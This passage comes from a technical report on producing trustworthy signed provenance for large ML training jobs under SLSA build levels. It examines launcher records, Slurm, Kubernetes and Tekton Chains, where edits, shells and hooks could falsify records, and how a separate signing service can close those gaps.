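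The security evidence is thinner. The researchers explain how the design answers several classes of threat, but they report no attempts to attack the system. They run jobs in read-only containers without administrator rights, but acknowledge that a flaw in the worker or the web interface might let someone bypass the record. A poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass because the service doesn't judge data quality. They also leave open whether TensorFlow's current model files can still carry code past the restricted loading mode, and suggest a format that holds only weights.

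The platform currently signs every record with a single key pair. The researchers suggest that in a production version, each approved organization could hold its own private key. This would weaken the design, because an organization could then sign a record for a model that the service never trained. The platform would need to add its own signature for the record to count as evidence from an independent party.

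If AIBoMGen spread one job over many machines, each worker would also have to authenticate the others before signing for the whole job.

The prototype supports the rule that a launcher may sign only if the platform's operators control all the code that can reach it, including code inside model files. The researchers suggest two ways to loosen this restriction on users' code. Trusted execution environments, which run programs in hardware-protected isolation, might allow more user code. Framework developers could also add standard interfaces through which outside tools monitor the training.

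### What launcher and framework records are good for

Launcher and framework records can meet Build L1, which SLSA recommends to teams that want some benefit quickly without changing how they build. This level helps with debugging, tracking which platforms a company uses, and catching mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that isn't in the official repository. Signing the launcher's record makes it possible to detect changes made after the job ends, but it doesn't raise the record to L2, because a tenant's code still generated the contents.

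The launcher's log of a training job also contains details that exist nowhere else. When one worker fails, torchrun restarts all of them, up to a limit the researcher sets, and the scheduler may record this as one uninterrupted job. Because torchrun can assign different ranks to a machine after a restart, the scheduler's list of machines does not show which ranks each one ran. If engineers later discover that a machine was producing wrong results, they need the launcher's log to work out which ranks ran on it and when.

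The order of the training data usually depends on a random seed and the number of workers, and torchrun can change the number of workers when machines join or leave. Only the framework can directly record which examples the job used at a given step, and which learning rate and batch size it applied. Researchers need all of this to repeat part of a run or to explain a sudden jump in the model's error.

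The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends a "claimant model", in which the producer of a model makes signed claims about it. It is sensible to treat launcher records the same way, as claims that the research team can later be held to. They belong in a separate attestation, signed under a different identity from the control plane's, so that a verifier does not mistake them for facts that the platform observed. The verifier can still compare the launcher's records with the platform's. If the launcher's record lists 60 machines and the scheduler allocated 64, someone should find out why. Even if the numbers match, the dataset digest in the launcher's record could be false.

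## Slurm as the build platform

Slurm's own programs run under accounts that researchers do not normally control, so the scheduler is a better signer than the launcher or the training framework. How much better depends on how Slurm is configured. A default installation keeps few records and lets researchers change a job in several ways after they submit it.

### The parts a verifier has to trust

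Slurm's controller, slurmctld, runs under a dedicated account called SlurmUser, while the node daemon, slurmd, normally runs as root. Another program, slurmdbd, writes accounting records to a MySQL database. According to SchedMD's *slurm.conf* documentation, Slurm keeps no accounting records until an administrator turns them on.

These programs need a way to recognize genuine requests, and SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* describes two. The usual one is MUNGE, a separate service that creates and checks credentials containing the sender's user and group IDs. Since version 23.11, Slurm also has a built-in equivalent. Each uses a single secret key, shared by the controller, the database machine and every compute machine, both to create credentials and to check them.

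Anyone who gains root on a single compute machine can therefore copy the key and create a credential for any user, including SlurmUser. A researcher who broke out of a container on one GPU machine could send requests to the controller as an administrator. A Slurm signer's trusted set has to include every machine that holds the key, and with MUNGE that includes the machines where users submit jobs.

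Slurm can also accept JSON Web Tokens, a common format for signed login tokens, from client programs. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* equates the ability to create these tokens with root access to the cluster. But a site can keep the signing key on only the controller and database machines, which leaves far fewer machines to protect.

Slurm already signs a credential when it launches a job step, and the credential expires after 120 seconds by default. Debian's newer copy of the *slurm.conf* reference lists MUNGE as the default tool for these signatures. The signatures authorize a launch but have no value as provenance, because they don't describe the job's outputs and every compute machine holds the key that makes them.

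### Who can edit a submitted job

Users change jobs with the scontrol command. SchedMD's current manual, *scontrol*, groups users by authorization level. Administrators are root, SlurmUser and anyone the site has given that level. Operators have the same powers over jobs, and SchedMD calls both groups privileged users. Account coordinators manage an account, the group that Slurm charges for a job's resources.

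| Action | Job's owner | Account coordinator | Privileged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the job's settings | Yes, within site policy | Yes, within site policy | Yes, without policy limits |
| Hold or requeue the job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspend or resume the job | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extend the time limit of a running job | No | No | Yes |
| Read the stored batch script | Yes | No | Yes |

Most settings can change only while the job is pending (waiting in the queue). Once it runs, the owner can still shorten its time limit or give up some of its machines. Giving up machines is one innocent reason a launcher's record might list 60 machines when the scheduler originally allocated 64.

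The working directory matters more for provenance than any of the resource settings. Suppose the approved batch script contains the command "torchrun train.py":

1. The researcher submits the script from the folder that holds the approved code.
2. While the job is pending, the researcher uses scontrol to change the working directory to a folder with a different train.py.
3. The job starts in the new folder and trains with the other file. The batch script is exactly the one that reviewers approved.

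SchedMD warns only about the accidental version of this, where a job fails to launch because it relied on relative paths. A signer should record the working directory when the job starts, and approved scripts should use full paths.

A job's owner, a coordinator or a privileged user can requeue a running, suspended or finished batch job, which returns it to the pending state. The settings that locked at launch should then become editable again, so a job could train for two weeks on approved code and two more on different code under the same job number. Slurm also requeues batch jobs automatically after a machine fails or when a higher-priority job displaces them, unless the site or the user has turned this off.

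A requeue resets the job's submission time. The accounting database keeps the original time, but a query returns it only if it includes duplicate entries. Provenance for a requeued job should record each attempt as a separate run, with its own settings and starting checkpoint.

### Shells inside a running job

A batch script normally starts a job's steps, but the job's owner can add one from outside the script. *How to Run Overlap Jobs in SLURM* (2024), a help page from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, recommends running srun with the overlap option and the job's number for monitoring and debugging. This command opens a shell that shares the running job's resources. A researcher could also use that shell to overwrite a checkpoint or kill a rank at a chosen moment.

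Slurm treats the shell as a job step, so it leaves a record if accounting is on. According to SchedMD's *sacct*, a job's record has one main entry plus one for each step. The shell's entry is evidence that somebody ran a shell in the job, but it doesn't contain what they typed. Sites can also cap the number of steps the database stores per job, and a researcher could then keep the shell out of the database by first running enough trivial steps to reach the cap.

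SSH logins leave even less of a record. Many sites install SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt*, a Linux login add-on that rejects users who have no job on the machine. It places each accepted login in a special step of the user's job, called extern, so that Slurm can track the login's processes and end them with the job.

The module requires a setting that creates the extern step in advance, whether or not anyone later logs in, so an extern entry in the accounting record isn't evidence of a login. The sample record that Mississippi State University publishes for its users includes an extern step beside the batch script and the user's program, and a reader can't tell from it whether anyone logged in during the job.

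The module also admits root unconditionally, and a common way of letting in other administrators makes their logins bypass it completely. If a user has several jobs on one machine, the module may attach the login to the wrong job. An operator who wants to record every outside influence therefore needs the SSH server's own logs. Refusing ordinary users' logins on the machines that train release models is simpler.

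### Code that runs at submission and launch

Administrators can add their own code at several points in a job's lifecycle. This code is part of the platform, and some of it is useful to a signer.

Submit plugins run inside the controller. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* defines two functions, job_submit for new jobs and job_modify for edits. The controller calls them no matter which command the user runs, and passes them the user's ID. The plugin can log, change or reject the request. Researchers can't avoid this check because it runs on the management machine.

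Slurm has a similar facility, the command-line filter, which can log every submission option along with the user's environment variables. The filter runs inside the submission command, under the researcher's account, so a researcher could bypass it with a modified client. Its logs are therefore more suitable for statistics than for evidence.

Some sites already use job_modify to restrict edits. Wichser (2021), in *Prevent users from updating their jobs*, posted a short hook that rejects any change to a job's quality of service, the setting that controls priority and limits, unless root makes the request. He said his site used the hook and believed it worked. A release cluster could use a similar hook to reject every edit. SchedMD documents job_modify for changes to a job's parameters, so a site should test whether it also catches requeue requests.

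Other hooks run on the compute machines. According to SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide*, slurmd runs a script called the prolog, normally as root, before a job's first step on each machine. A task prolog runs later under the user's account and can set or remove environment variables for the ranks.

Arch Linux's *SPANK*, the manual page for Slurm 25.11, describes SPANK plugins as a way to modify the job launch code without access to Slurm's source. A plugin can overwrite any variable in the job's environment, and one of its functions runs for each task before Slurm drops its elevated privileges. For example, a plugin could set PYTHON_EXEC to change the program that torchrun starts, without changing the batch script or any copy of the environment that Slurm saved at submission.

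Slurm rereads its list of SPANK plugins at every job launch. An administrator could add a plugin and remove it once a job has started, and that job would keep running with the altered environment. L3 does not cover malicious insiders, but the site can make this attack harder by requiring a second person to approve changes to the plugin list and by recording the list's digest in each job's provenance.

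### The batch script and the files it calls

The submission command, sbatch, finishes only after it has transferred the batch script to the controller. The user can then edit or delete the original without affecting the job, according to *How to display the batch script for a running job* from the German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ).

This protection covers only the batch script, because Slurm moves no other user files, according to SchedMD's *sbatch*. In the pretraining job, the script might be 30 lines long and refer to a container image, a training program and a configuration file, all on shared storage. The controller has the script's exact text but only the paths to the other files. If the job waits in the queue for three days, it will load whatever is at those paths when it starts. Edits to the shared files can also affect the job while it runs.

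A batch script can narrow the gap by copying the code, image and configuration to each machine's local disk, comparing their digests with values written in the script, and stopping if any differ. The signer then only has to sign the script's digest, which also fixes the digests of the other files. The script has to copy the files before checking them, because otherwise somebody could swap a file on shared storage after the check and before the job uses it. The check still runs under the researcher's account, so it is only as reliable as the measures that keep the same user's other processes away from the job.

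### What Slurm records, and whether an edit leaves a trace

When accounting is on, the database contains the job's owner, times, machines, status and steps. It stores the batch script and the submission environment only if the administrator enables two further options. Slurm has a copy of the environment only for jobs submitted with sbatch.

A site might leave these options off for practical reasons. In a discussion archived by The Mail Archive (2023), Paul Edmon recalled that stored scripts had made his site's database too large to upgrade, so his team had to delete them. Slurm has since begun hashing scripts to keep only one copy of duplicates, and he found that the database's growth became manageable.

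In SchedMD's *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?* (2025), a support engineer confirms that the setting for deleting old job records also deletes their scripts. Models often stay in use longer than sites keep accounting data, so a signer should save its own copy of the script.

The database can also have gaps. If the controller can't reach the database, it holds a limited number of messages in memory until the connection returns. With Slurm's default job limit and 64 machines, that limit is about 20,000 messages, which a busy cluster could exceed during a long outage.

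Slurm's accounting has entries for jobs and steps but no separate entry for an edit to a job, so an auditor has to look for edits in the controller's log. A SchedMD support ticket, *scontrol fails to update a partition for a job* (2015), reproduces the log of a job whose partition (the group of machines it may use) somebody changed before it started. Slurm's own log line gives the time, the job number and the new partition, but not who made the change. The user ID, root's, appears on the line before, and only because the site's submit plugin printed it.

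So an edit leaves a trace, though a default installation may not connect it to a person. To fix this, administrators can log every edit from job_modify, or they can turn on a debugging flag that prints the address, authenticated user and type of each request the controller receives, but not the new values. In either case the log is a text file on the management machine that an administrator could alter, so a site should copy each line to a separate system as it appears.

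A job's comment is an unreliable place to record the approved commit or the dataset's digest. Slurm can copy comments into the database, but the job's owner can change the comment at any time before the job finishes. Slurm also has an administrator's comment, which only administrators can set and which the database always stores. A trusted service could put verified values there.

### Where to make the signature

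Slurm offers plugins that send a finished job's record to a text file, MySQL, Elasticsearch, Kafka or a script the site chooses. None of them creates or signs provenance, and neither do the submission plugins that SchedMD supplies. A site that wants signed provenance from Slurm should expect to write the signer itself, and it can go in four places.

When a job ends, slurmd runs the site's epilog script as root on every machine in the job. The script can inspect its machine, but using it to sign would put the signing key on 64 computers that run researchers' code. Also, no single copy of the script can inspect the whole job.

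Slurm can run a script called the controller's epilog on the management machine when a job's allocation ends. The script receives the job number, owner, working directory, list of machines, exit code and number of restarts, which is much of what provenance needs. It doesn't receive the batch script, and SchedMD advises against calling Slurm commands from an epilog to fetch it. Epilogs are also supposed to be short, but hashing a 5-terabyte checkpoint would take about 12 minutes at the speed Sigstore measured for its signing tool. If the epilog fails, Slurm logs the failure and continues, so a model could go unsigned without anyone noticing.

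A **submit plugin** is the best place to catch edits, since it receives each one together with the editor's ID, but it is a poor place to sign. Plugins written in Lua, the scripting language SchedMD recommends for them, run one at a time while the controller holds internal locks, so a slow signing service would stall the whole cluster. The plugin's version of a job may also differ from the one that runs. Nielsen (2023), in *Change something in user's script using job_submit.lua plugin*, quotes a user who tried to rewrite a batch script from job_modify and found that the job ran the original.

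**A separate service that reads the database** can run on its own machine with its own key, away from both the researchers and the controller. It can take as long as it needs to hash checkpoints, and it can search for finished jobs that have no signed record. But it relies on the database, so the trusted set also includes everyone who can write to the database.

The separate service is the best choice for the signature, with the hooks feeding it. For the pretraining job, the process could look like this:

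1. The submit plugin rejects jobs that don't follow the approved template. If an edit arrives later, it sends the new values and the editor's ID to the signing service.
2. When the job starts, a controller prolog reports the actual working directory, machines and restart count.
3. When the job ends, the controller's epilog reports the exit code and finishing time.
4. The service reads the stored script and the list of steps from the database, compares them with the reports, adds the checkpoint's digest and signs.

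Slurm doesn't list the files that a job wrote, so either the job has to report the checkpoint's digest or the platform has to compute it from files in a folder it assigned to the job. SLSA accepts a digest from the job even at L3, but the service receiving it still has to know which job sent it. MUNGE credentials identify the user, not the job, so they can't distinguish between two jobs from the same researcher. The prolog could give each job its own secret, or the job could present an identity token if the platform issues one.

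The service should be careful with data that the epilogs receive from users. The job's name and comment come from the user. Any variable that begins with "SPANK_" may also come from the user, since SPANK functions running within the user's own srun command can set these. Slurm adds the prefix so that users can't inject arbitrary variables into scripts that run as root.

### Which SLSA levels a Slurm cluster can reach

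| Question | Default installation | With a separate signing service and a locked-down release partition |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signer outside the tenant's control? | Slurm has no signer, though its controller is outside the researcher's control | Yes, if no researcher can get root on a machine that holds the shared key |
| Does it have first-hand access to the facts? | The request, machines and times | Also the script, edits and steps, but still not the data the job reads |
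| Is the key out of reach of the job's code? | No, the only keys are the ones that compute machines share | Yes, the signing key is on a separate machine |
| Does the record include later influence? | No | Yes for edits, steps and logins; changes to shared files need other controls |

Build L1 is easy. Any site with accounting turned on can generate a record automatically from the database and attach the checkpoint's digest.

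Most professionally run clusters can meet Build L2. A shared cluster counts as a hosted platform, and a signing service that gets its data from the controller and the database meets the requirement that the data come from the platform. The extra work is mainly setting up that service and checking that researchers have neither root nor operator rights. A site that lets researchers run privileged containers fails this check, because such containers can usually give them root on the machine and therefore access to the shared key.

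Build L3 is not realistic for the partition where researchers do their daily work, because one researcher's jobs can change each other's files. By default, those jobs may also share a machine's temporary folder, where one job can leave files for the next. An optional Slurm plugin gives each job a private temporary folder, and an epilog can delete leftover files, but neither separates the jobs on shared storage.

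A dedicated release partition has a better chance, and the most useful change there is to have someone other than the researcher own the job. The researcher asks a release service for a run, and the service submits the job under an account it controls. The researcher then can't edit or requeue the job, and pam_slurm_adopt would refuse their SSH login because they have no job on those machines. Account coordinators would keep their powers over the job, so the release account should have no coordinators.

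The training code still runs as the job's owner and could use scontrol to edit the job or start new steps. The submit plugin can reject the edits, and steps that the approved code starts are part of the build. Each release job needs its own Linux account, or concurrent releases could overwrite each other's checkpoints. The partition also needs its own builder.id, so that a verifier can trust it at L3 and the rest of the cluster only at L2.

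## Kubernetes as the build platform

On a Slurm cluster, one program accepts a job, stores its script, decides when and where it runs, and tells the machines to start it. Kubernetes divides that work among several programs, and the one called the scheduler only chooses machines.

### How Kubernetes represents a training job

The smallest unit that Kubernetes runs is a pod, a group of one or more containers that share storage and a network address. The pretraining job would need 64 pods, each with 8 GPUs and its own copy of torchrun. Researchers usually write a Job instead of creating pods themselves. A Job is an object that contains a pod template and the number of pods to make from it. The pods are created by a controller, a program that watches the cluster's stored objects and acts when the cluster doesn't match them, for example by replacing a pod whose machine has failed.

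Training teams often add further layers. JobSet, an add-on, manages several Jobs as one unit. Kubeflow, a collection of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes, has an object called TrainJob that refers to a template called a runtime. Platform engineers usually maintain the runtime, and the researcher may have written only the TrainJob. Kubeflow's controller combines the two into a JobSet, so a record of the TrainJob alone omits everything that came from the runtime.

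For the pretraining job, the path from request to running process looks like this:

1. The researcher sends a TrainJob to the API server, the cluster's central interface. The API server checks the researcher's permissions and runs its admission controllers, plugins that can reject or change a request. It then stores the result in a database called etcd.
2. The Kubeflow controller creates a JobSet, and the JobSet controller creates a Job. Each of these is a new request to the API server and goes through admission again.
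3. If the site uses Kueue, a queueing add-on, the work stays suspended until enough GPUs are free. A suspended Job exists in the database but has no running pods.
4. The Job controller creates 64 pods from the template.
5. The scheduler picks a machine for each pod.
6. On each machine, the kubelet has the container runtime fetch the image and start the container.

### Why "the scheduler" names too little

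The scheduler adds only the name of a machine to a pod. Kubernetes' *Pods* calls this step binding and notes that it happens only once in a pod's lifetime. The scheduler does not choose the image or the command, and it would place a pod with a backdoored image the same way it places one with an approved image. A pod whose definition already names a machine skips the scheduler.

Newer versions of Kubernetes give the scheduler more to do for large jobs, but its role is still to place pods. In gang scheduling, which reached beta in version 1.37, the scheduler treats a set of pods as one group. According to Kubernetes' description, it takes a snapshot of the cluster, looks for a machine for every pod in the group, and binds none of them if too few fit. Other programs supply the group's rules. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-5547*, the Job controller translates the user's scheduling settings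 into the objects that the scheduler reads, unless a parent controller such as JobSet's has already done so.

A builder.id that named only the scheduler would leave out the API server, admission plugins, controllers and kubelets, all of which can change what runs. A Job's managedBy field, stable since Kubernetes 1.35, can assign the Job to an outside controller instead of the built-in one, and a verifier would then have to trust that controller too. The field can't change after the Job is created, so a signer can reliably check it.

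In Kubernetes, the API server, built-in controllers and scheduler make up the "control plane". They are the closest match to SLSA's control plane, although they don't produce provenance. As with Slurm, the builder.id should identify one particular cluster, but for Kubernetes that includes the cluster's add-ons. If a separate service submits jobs and signs the records, Kubernetes may instead be what SLSA's draft Build Environment track calls the host interface, through which a build platform requests its machines.

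### What can change, who can change it and where it shows

Kubernetes grants permissions by object type and action, usually within a namespace, a named division of the cluster that might belong to one team. The built-in "edit" role is convenient to give researchers in their own namespace, and it lets them change Jobs and run commands inside pods.

A change can show up in the Job, an individual pod or the audit log, which is an optional record of requests to the API server.

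| Change | Permission needed | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| An admission webhook rewrites a request | Control of the webhook or its configuration | The result is in the Job or pod; the webhook's role is only in the audit log |
| Someone alters the resources of a suspended Job | Update Jobs | The latest values are in the Job; earlier ones are only in the audit log |
| Someone changes the number of pods in a running Job | Update Jobs | The same |
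| Someone replaces the Job around its running pods | Delete and create Jobs | The new Job has an unusual selector; the old Job is only in the audit log |
| Someone changes a running pod's container image | Update pods | The pod, but not the Job |
| Someone adds a debugging container | Update the pod's ephemeral containers | The pod, but not the Job |
| Someone runs a command in a container | Use of the pod's exec function | Only the audit log, without what the person types into a shell |
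| Someone goes directly to a kubelet | Use of the node's proxy function, or network access to a badly configured kubelet | Nowhere in Kubernetes |
| Someone uses root access on a machine, or writes to etcd | Access to the machine or to an etcd certificate | Changes to stored objects may be visible, but nothing identifies who made them |

### Rewriting a request at admission

A mutating admission webhook is a service that the API server calls before storing an object, and the service can send back changes. Companies use webhooks to add storage mounts, network settings or security defaults. The same mechanism could add the PYTHON_EXEC variable, which makes torchrun start a different program.

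A webhook that rewrites Jobs adds the extra variable to the stored template, while one that rewrites pods adds it only to the 64 pods and leaves the Job as the researcher wrote it. In the second case, a signer that reads the Job would report the approved template and miss the variable.

Even a signer that reads the pods can't separate the researcher's settings from the platform's additions, because the stored object contains only the combined result. The audit log can supply this distinction, which a record needs to list the external parameters correctly. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, an audit entry at the basic level shows which webhook changed a request, and an entry at a more detailed level also shows the exact change.

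For provenance, a signer should read the object the API server stored, not the copy a webhook received, because another webhook may change the object afterwards. Validating webhooks run after all the rewriting, so they are the right place to enforce rules, but the API server may still fail to store the object.

By default, the API server rejects a request if it can't reach a webhook that should check it. Administrators can set the webhook's failure policy to "Ignore" so that an outage doesn't block the cluster. Requests then pass unchecked if the webhook exceeds its time limit (10 seconds by default), so anyone able to overload the webhook could get around it.

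Administrators who can edit the webhook configuration can also remove a check, submit a job and put the check back. Kubernetes 1.37 makes this harder because it moved to beta a feature that loads admission policies from files on the API server's disk (Kubernetes, 2026). These policies can protect the ordinary admission settings from changes. An administrator would then need access to the API server's machine, which far fewer people should have.

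### Changing a Job while it is suspended

A Job's pod template is mostly fixed once the Job starts. Kubernetes allows more changes while a Job is suspended, because queue controllers need to fit it into free capacity. They have long been able to change where its pods may run, along with the template's labels and annotations (free-form notes). A training script can read its own pod's annotations, so a dataset path or learning rate stored there can be changed while the Job is suspended.

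Version 1.36, released in April 2026, extended this to hardware by turning on by default a feature that lets a queue controller or administrator change the CPU, memory and GPU requests of a suspended Job. In the Kubernetes example, a training Job requests 4 GPUs, the controller finds only 2 free, and it halves the request before resuming the Job. The change is allowed even if the Job has already run, provided that all its active pods have stopped. According to the Kubernetes documentation for Jobs, the client making the change can differ from the one that created the Job and needs no administrator rights.

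This can matter a great deal for model weights. Suppose the pretraining job runs for two weeks with 8 GPUs per pod, and a controller then suspends it, cuts the request to 4 and resumes it. If the launcher starts one rank per GPU, the job now has 256 ranks instead of 512. If the script also sets its batch size per GPU, each training step uses half as much data, even though the code and configuration file haven't changed.

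At the end of the run, the Job specifies 4 GPUs per pod. Its start time is the time of the last resumption, so two weeks of training appear to be missing. The only remaining sign is a status entry showing that the Job was suspended at some point. Kubernetes also creates events for each suspension and resumption, but deletes them after an hour by default.

Kubernetes' *KEP-5440*, the design document for the feature, confirms that no status field or metric marks the feature's use. Audit entries that contain only metadata don't show which fields changed. To find out, an operator needs the most detailed audit level, which includes the full Job after each change, and an earlier copy of the Job to compare it with.

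In version 1.37, the current release, the feature is still in beta, and administrators can switch it off. The design document targets a stable release in version 1.38, scheduled for December 16, 2026. Administrators could then no longer switch the feature off. Those who want fixed resources on a production cluster should therefore enforce them with an admission policy, which will keep working after the upgrade.

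The number of pods can also change while a Job runs. Users can raise or lower the total in an Indexed Job, which gives each pod a number. One intended use of this feature is PyTorch training. The stored Job shows only the latest total.

### Changing pods and their templates

In general, an edit to a pod template doesn't affect pods that already exist. It applies to their replacements, so after a machine failure one pod could run different code from the other 63. Kubernetes blocks most such edits for a Job that has started, but its documentation describes a way around this for users who want the remaining pods of a Job to follow a new template:

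1. The user deletes the Job with an option that leaves its pods running.
2. The user creates a new Job with a different template and sets its selector, the rule by which a Job recognizes its pods, to match the old ones.
3. The new Job takes over the running pods. If one fails, the controller makes its replacement from the new template.

If a new Job takes over from an old one, a signer that reads the new Job at the end would attribute the old Job's work to the new Job's template. The signer should identify each Job by the unique ID that Kubernetes assigns, because names can be reused, and it should reject Jobs that set their own selectors.

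Editing a pod directly is simpler. Kubernetes allows changes to only a few fields of a running pod, but the container image is one of them. If a researcher changes the image on one pod, the kubelet replaces that container with one from the new image. The ranks on the other machines lose contact with it, and if torchrun's restart limit allows, all 512 ranks restart from the last checkpoint. One of the 64 machines now runs unapproved code and its results reach the others at every step, while the Job still names the approved image.

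The pod does contain evidence, but only until it is deleted. Its status shows the image the container is using, and its generation number rises with each edit to its specification. If a researcher changes the image and later changes it back, the generation number will still be higher than those of the other 63 pods.

The image behind a name can also change without anyone editing the template. A tag such as "training:latest" can point to one image on the first day and another when a replacement pod starts three weeks later, so approved templates should specify images by digest.

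### Shells and debugging containers

The kubectl exec command lets a user run a program or open a shell inside a running container. Neither the Job nor the pod records this. The audit log can record the request, but GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* explains that it doesn't capture the output or what someone types into an interactive shell. A command that copies a file over a checkpoint would therefore appear in the log if it was included in the request, but not if someone typed it into a shell.

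Kubernetes also lets users add an ephemeral container, a temporary container for debugging, to a running pod. This leaves a better trace than exec because Kubernetes doesn't let anyone remove the container from the pod's specification afterwards. The specification lists the container's image and starting command, but not what the user typed in the container.

### Access that bypasses the API server

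The API server can log only the requests it receives, and the Kubernetes documentation lists several ways to bypass it. Someone with access to a machine's container runtime can start containers there or interact with running ones. Someone who can write to the machine's static pod folder can add a pod that the kubelet runs without going through the API server. That pod runs even if it fails the admission checks, and it won't appear in the cluster's records if its namespace is invalid. Someone with the right certificate can change etcd directly, with no admission check or audit entry.

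The kubelet's own interface is the route administrators are most likely to open by accident. Monitoring tools often need data from it, and the broad nodes/proxy permission that provides this data also allows commands to be run in every pod on the machine. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that even the "get" form of the permission, which looks read-only, is enough to run commands. Narrower permissions for routine monitoring became stable in version 1.36, so a cluster for release training should have little reason to grant the broad one.

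Kubernetes 1.37 also adds experimental support for saving and restoring a pod. This could help a long training run survive a machine failure, but a restored pod starts from saved memory as well as from its image. Provenance would therefore have to list the saved state as a dependency, just as it lists the checkpoint that a job resumes from.

### Whether the audit log can fill the gaps

Several of the changes above are visible only in the audit log, which a default installation may not have. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that the API server logs nothing unless an administrator supplies a policy file. The first rule that matches a request sets how much detail the log keeps, and requests that match no rule leave no entry. A rule for pods doesn't cover exec or ephemeral containers, which need their own rules, so an administrator could log every pod edit in full and still have no record of shells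 opened in those pods.

Audit entries can also be lost in delivery. When the API server sends them to another service, it normally holds them in a buffer (10,000 entries by default) and discards new ones if the buffer overflows. Writing to a local file is safer because the server normally waits for each entry to be written. As with Slurm's log, a separate program should copy the file elsewhere. Companies that rent a managed Kubernetes service often can't choose the audit policy and have to check what their provider records.

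### Where to make the signature

If a researcher swaps the image on one pod for six hours, restores it, and lets the job finish, the Job object will still list the approved image and show that all its pods succeeded. A signer that reads only this object will pair the approved parameters with weights that the approved job would not have produced. The attacker in SLSA's example wants this false record, and the signer would produce it without being compromised.

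The signer therefore has to follow the job from start to finish. Kubernetes doesn't include one. Tekton Chains signs records of pipelines that run on Kubernetes, but a training job submitted outside a pipeline needs a signer of its own. A site could build one as a controller with its own key, on machines that run no researchers' code:

1. When a Job appears, the signer adds a finalizer, a marker that prevents Kubernetes from fully deleting the Job until the signer removes it. It does the same for each pod. Without this, a user could set the Job to delete itself and its pods as soon as it finishes.
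2. The signer saves every version of the Job and its pods, including the image digest that each container used.
3. It collects the audit entries for the Job and its pods, including any shells and debugging containers. It also needs them to fill gaps in its own copies, since it could miss a short-lived edit while disconnected from the API server.
4. When the Job ends, the signer lists each restart or resumption as a separate stage with its own resources, image and starting checkpoint. It then adds the final checkpoint's digest and signs.

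If the ranks report the digest, Kubernetes can issue each pod its own service-account token, which the pod can use to identify itself to the signer. This token is a better starting point than a MUNGE credential.

A researcher with permission to edit Jobs and pods can normally remove the finalizers, which defeats the first step. An admission policy should restrict their removal to the signer and the controllers that need to do it.

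### A shared cluster and a production cluster

The answers to the four questions differ between a cluster where researchers work every day and one that only trains models for release. In the table, both clusters are assumed to have the signer described above.

| Question | Shared research cluster | Dedicated production cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signer outside the tenant's control? | Yes, if researchers can't run privileged pods or change admission settings | Yes, and researchers have no write access at all |
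| Does it have first-hand access to the facts? | Objects, images, machines and times, but not the data the job reads | The same |
| Is the key out of reach of the job's code? | Yes, if the signer has separate machines and researchers can't read its namespace's secrets | Yes, and admission policies reject privileged pods |
| Does the record include later influence? | Partly: edits and the opening of shells, but not what people do in them | Mostly: policies block edits and shells, but access to machines needs separate logs |

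A shared cluster can reasonably reach Build L2. Kubernetes has one advantage over Slurm here, because its machines don't all hold the same secret key. Each kubelet has its own credential, and the usual configuration limits that credential to the kubelet's own machine and the pods on it. Someone who breaks out of a container could still take the credentials of other pods on that machine, so the signer should never share a machine with research jobs.

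The shared cluster is unlikely to reach Build L3, for the same reasons as a Slurm partition used for daily work. On the production cluster, a release service can own the jobs, as on Slurm, and researchers can have read-only access. Admission policies can reject shells, debugging containers and edits to running pods. Engineers who need to investigate a problem can copy a checkpoint to the research cluster and reproduce the problem there.

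The site still has to decide how to handle changes that its own controllers make. Kueue may legitimately give a suspended job fewer GPUs, and Kubeflow must be able to create the objects beneath a TrainJob. Every add-on that can edit Jobs or pods, or use the nodes/proxy permission, belongs to the trusted set, and a research cluster may have dozens of them. A production cluster that runs one kind of job can work with far fewer, which may reduce the trusted set more than any single policy would.

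## Generating training provenance with Tekton Chains

Tekton Chains is the closest thing Kubernetes has to a ready-made provenance signer. It can describe training accurately when the training runs inside a Tekton pipeline. A job on 64 machines normally runs outside the pipeline that starts it, in which case the record covers little more than the request to start the job.

### Pipelines as Kubernetes objects

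Tekton runs build pipelines on Kubernetes. Its basic unit is a Task, a list of steps that run in order, each in its own container. A Pipeline links several Tasks. To run one, a user creates a PipelineRun, an object that names the Pipeline and supplies its parameters. Tekton's controllers create a TaskRun for each Task and a pod for each TaskRun, then record the outcome in the TaskRuns and the PipelineRun.

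Chains is a separate controller that signs provenance for finished runs. Google (2021) introduced it as an observer that could run in a different trust domain from the builds. In the standard installation, Chains has its own namespace but shares a cluster with the pipelines, so the cluster's administrators control both. According to Tekton's security self-assessment, a single program watches the runs and signs and stores the provenance.

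The researcher's steps do not hold the signing key. Tekton's *Supply Chain Security* says the key can be stored in a Kubernetes secret or in a key management service from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Vault. Anyone who can read secrets in Chains' namespace can copy a key stored there, so a key management service is the better choice for release training. Chains also reads its settings from that namespace, so anyone with write access to them can change the builder.id or stop Chains from storing records.

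### One run, from request to log entry

Tekton's *Getting Started Supply Chain Security* builds a small container image and prints the resulting record in full. The run took 22 seconds and went like this:

1. The user created a PipelineRun with one parameter, the registry address for the finished image.
2. Tekton ran two Tasks. One wrote a Dockerfile, the recipe for an image. The other used Kaniko, an image-building tool, to build the image and upload it.
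3. Kaniko wrote the image's digest to a file, and another step wrote the image's address to a second file. Tekton calls such values results. A small program that Tekton adds to each step's container passed them to the TaskRun controller, which copied them into the TaskRun.
4. Chains took a snapshot of the finished run and converted it to SLSA provenance.
5. Chains signed the provenance with its key.
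6. Chains stored the record and its signature as annotations on the PipelineRun.

Chains can also store records in a container registry, a storage bucket or a database. *Artifact Storage in Tekton Chains* (Tekton, 2026) lists annotations as the default and says that a large record may not fit in them. Annotations also disappear when somebody deletes the run. Red Hat's *Using Tekton Chains for OpenShift Pipelines supply chain security* describes a packaged version of Chains that stores records in a registry by default.

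The tutorial skips an optional step, adding an entry to a transparency log, an append-only list of signing events. When an administrator turns this on, Chains uploads the record and adds the entry's address to the run's annotations. Red Hat's version leaves this off by default. Red Hat's version also has a manual mode that logs only runs with a certain annotation, so a user who can annotate a run can decide whether it is logged.

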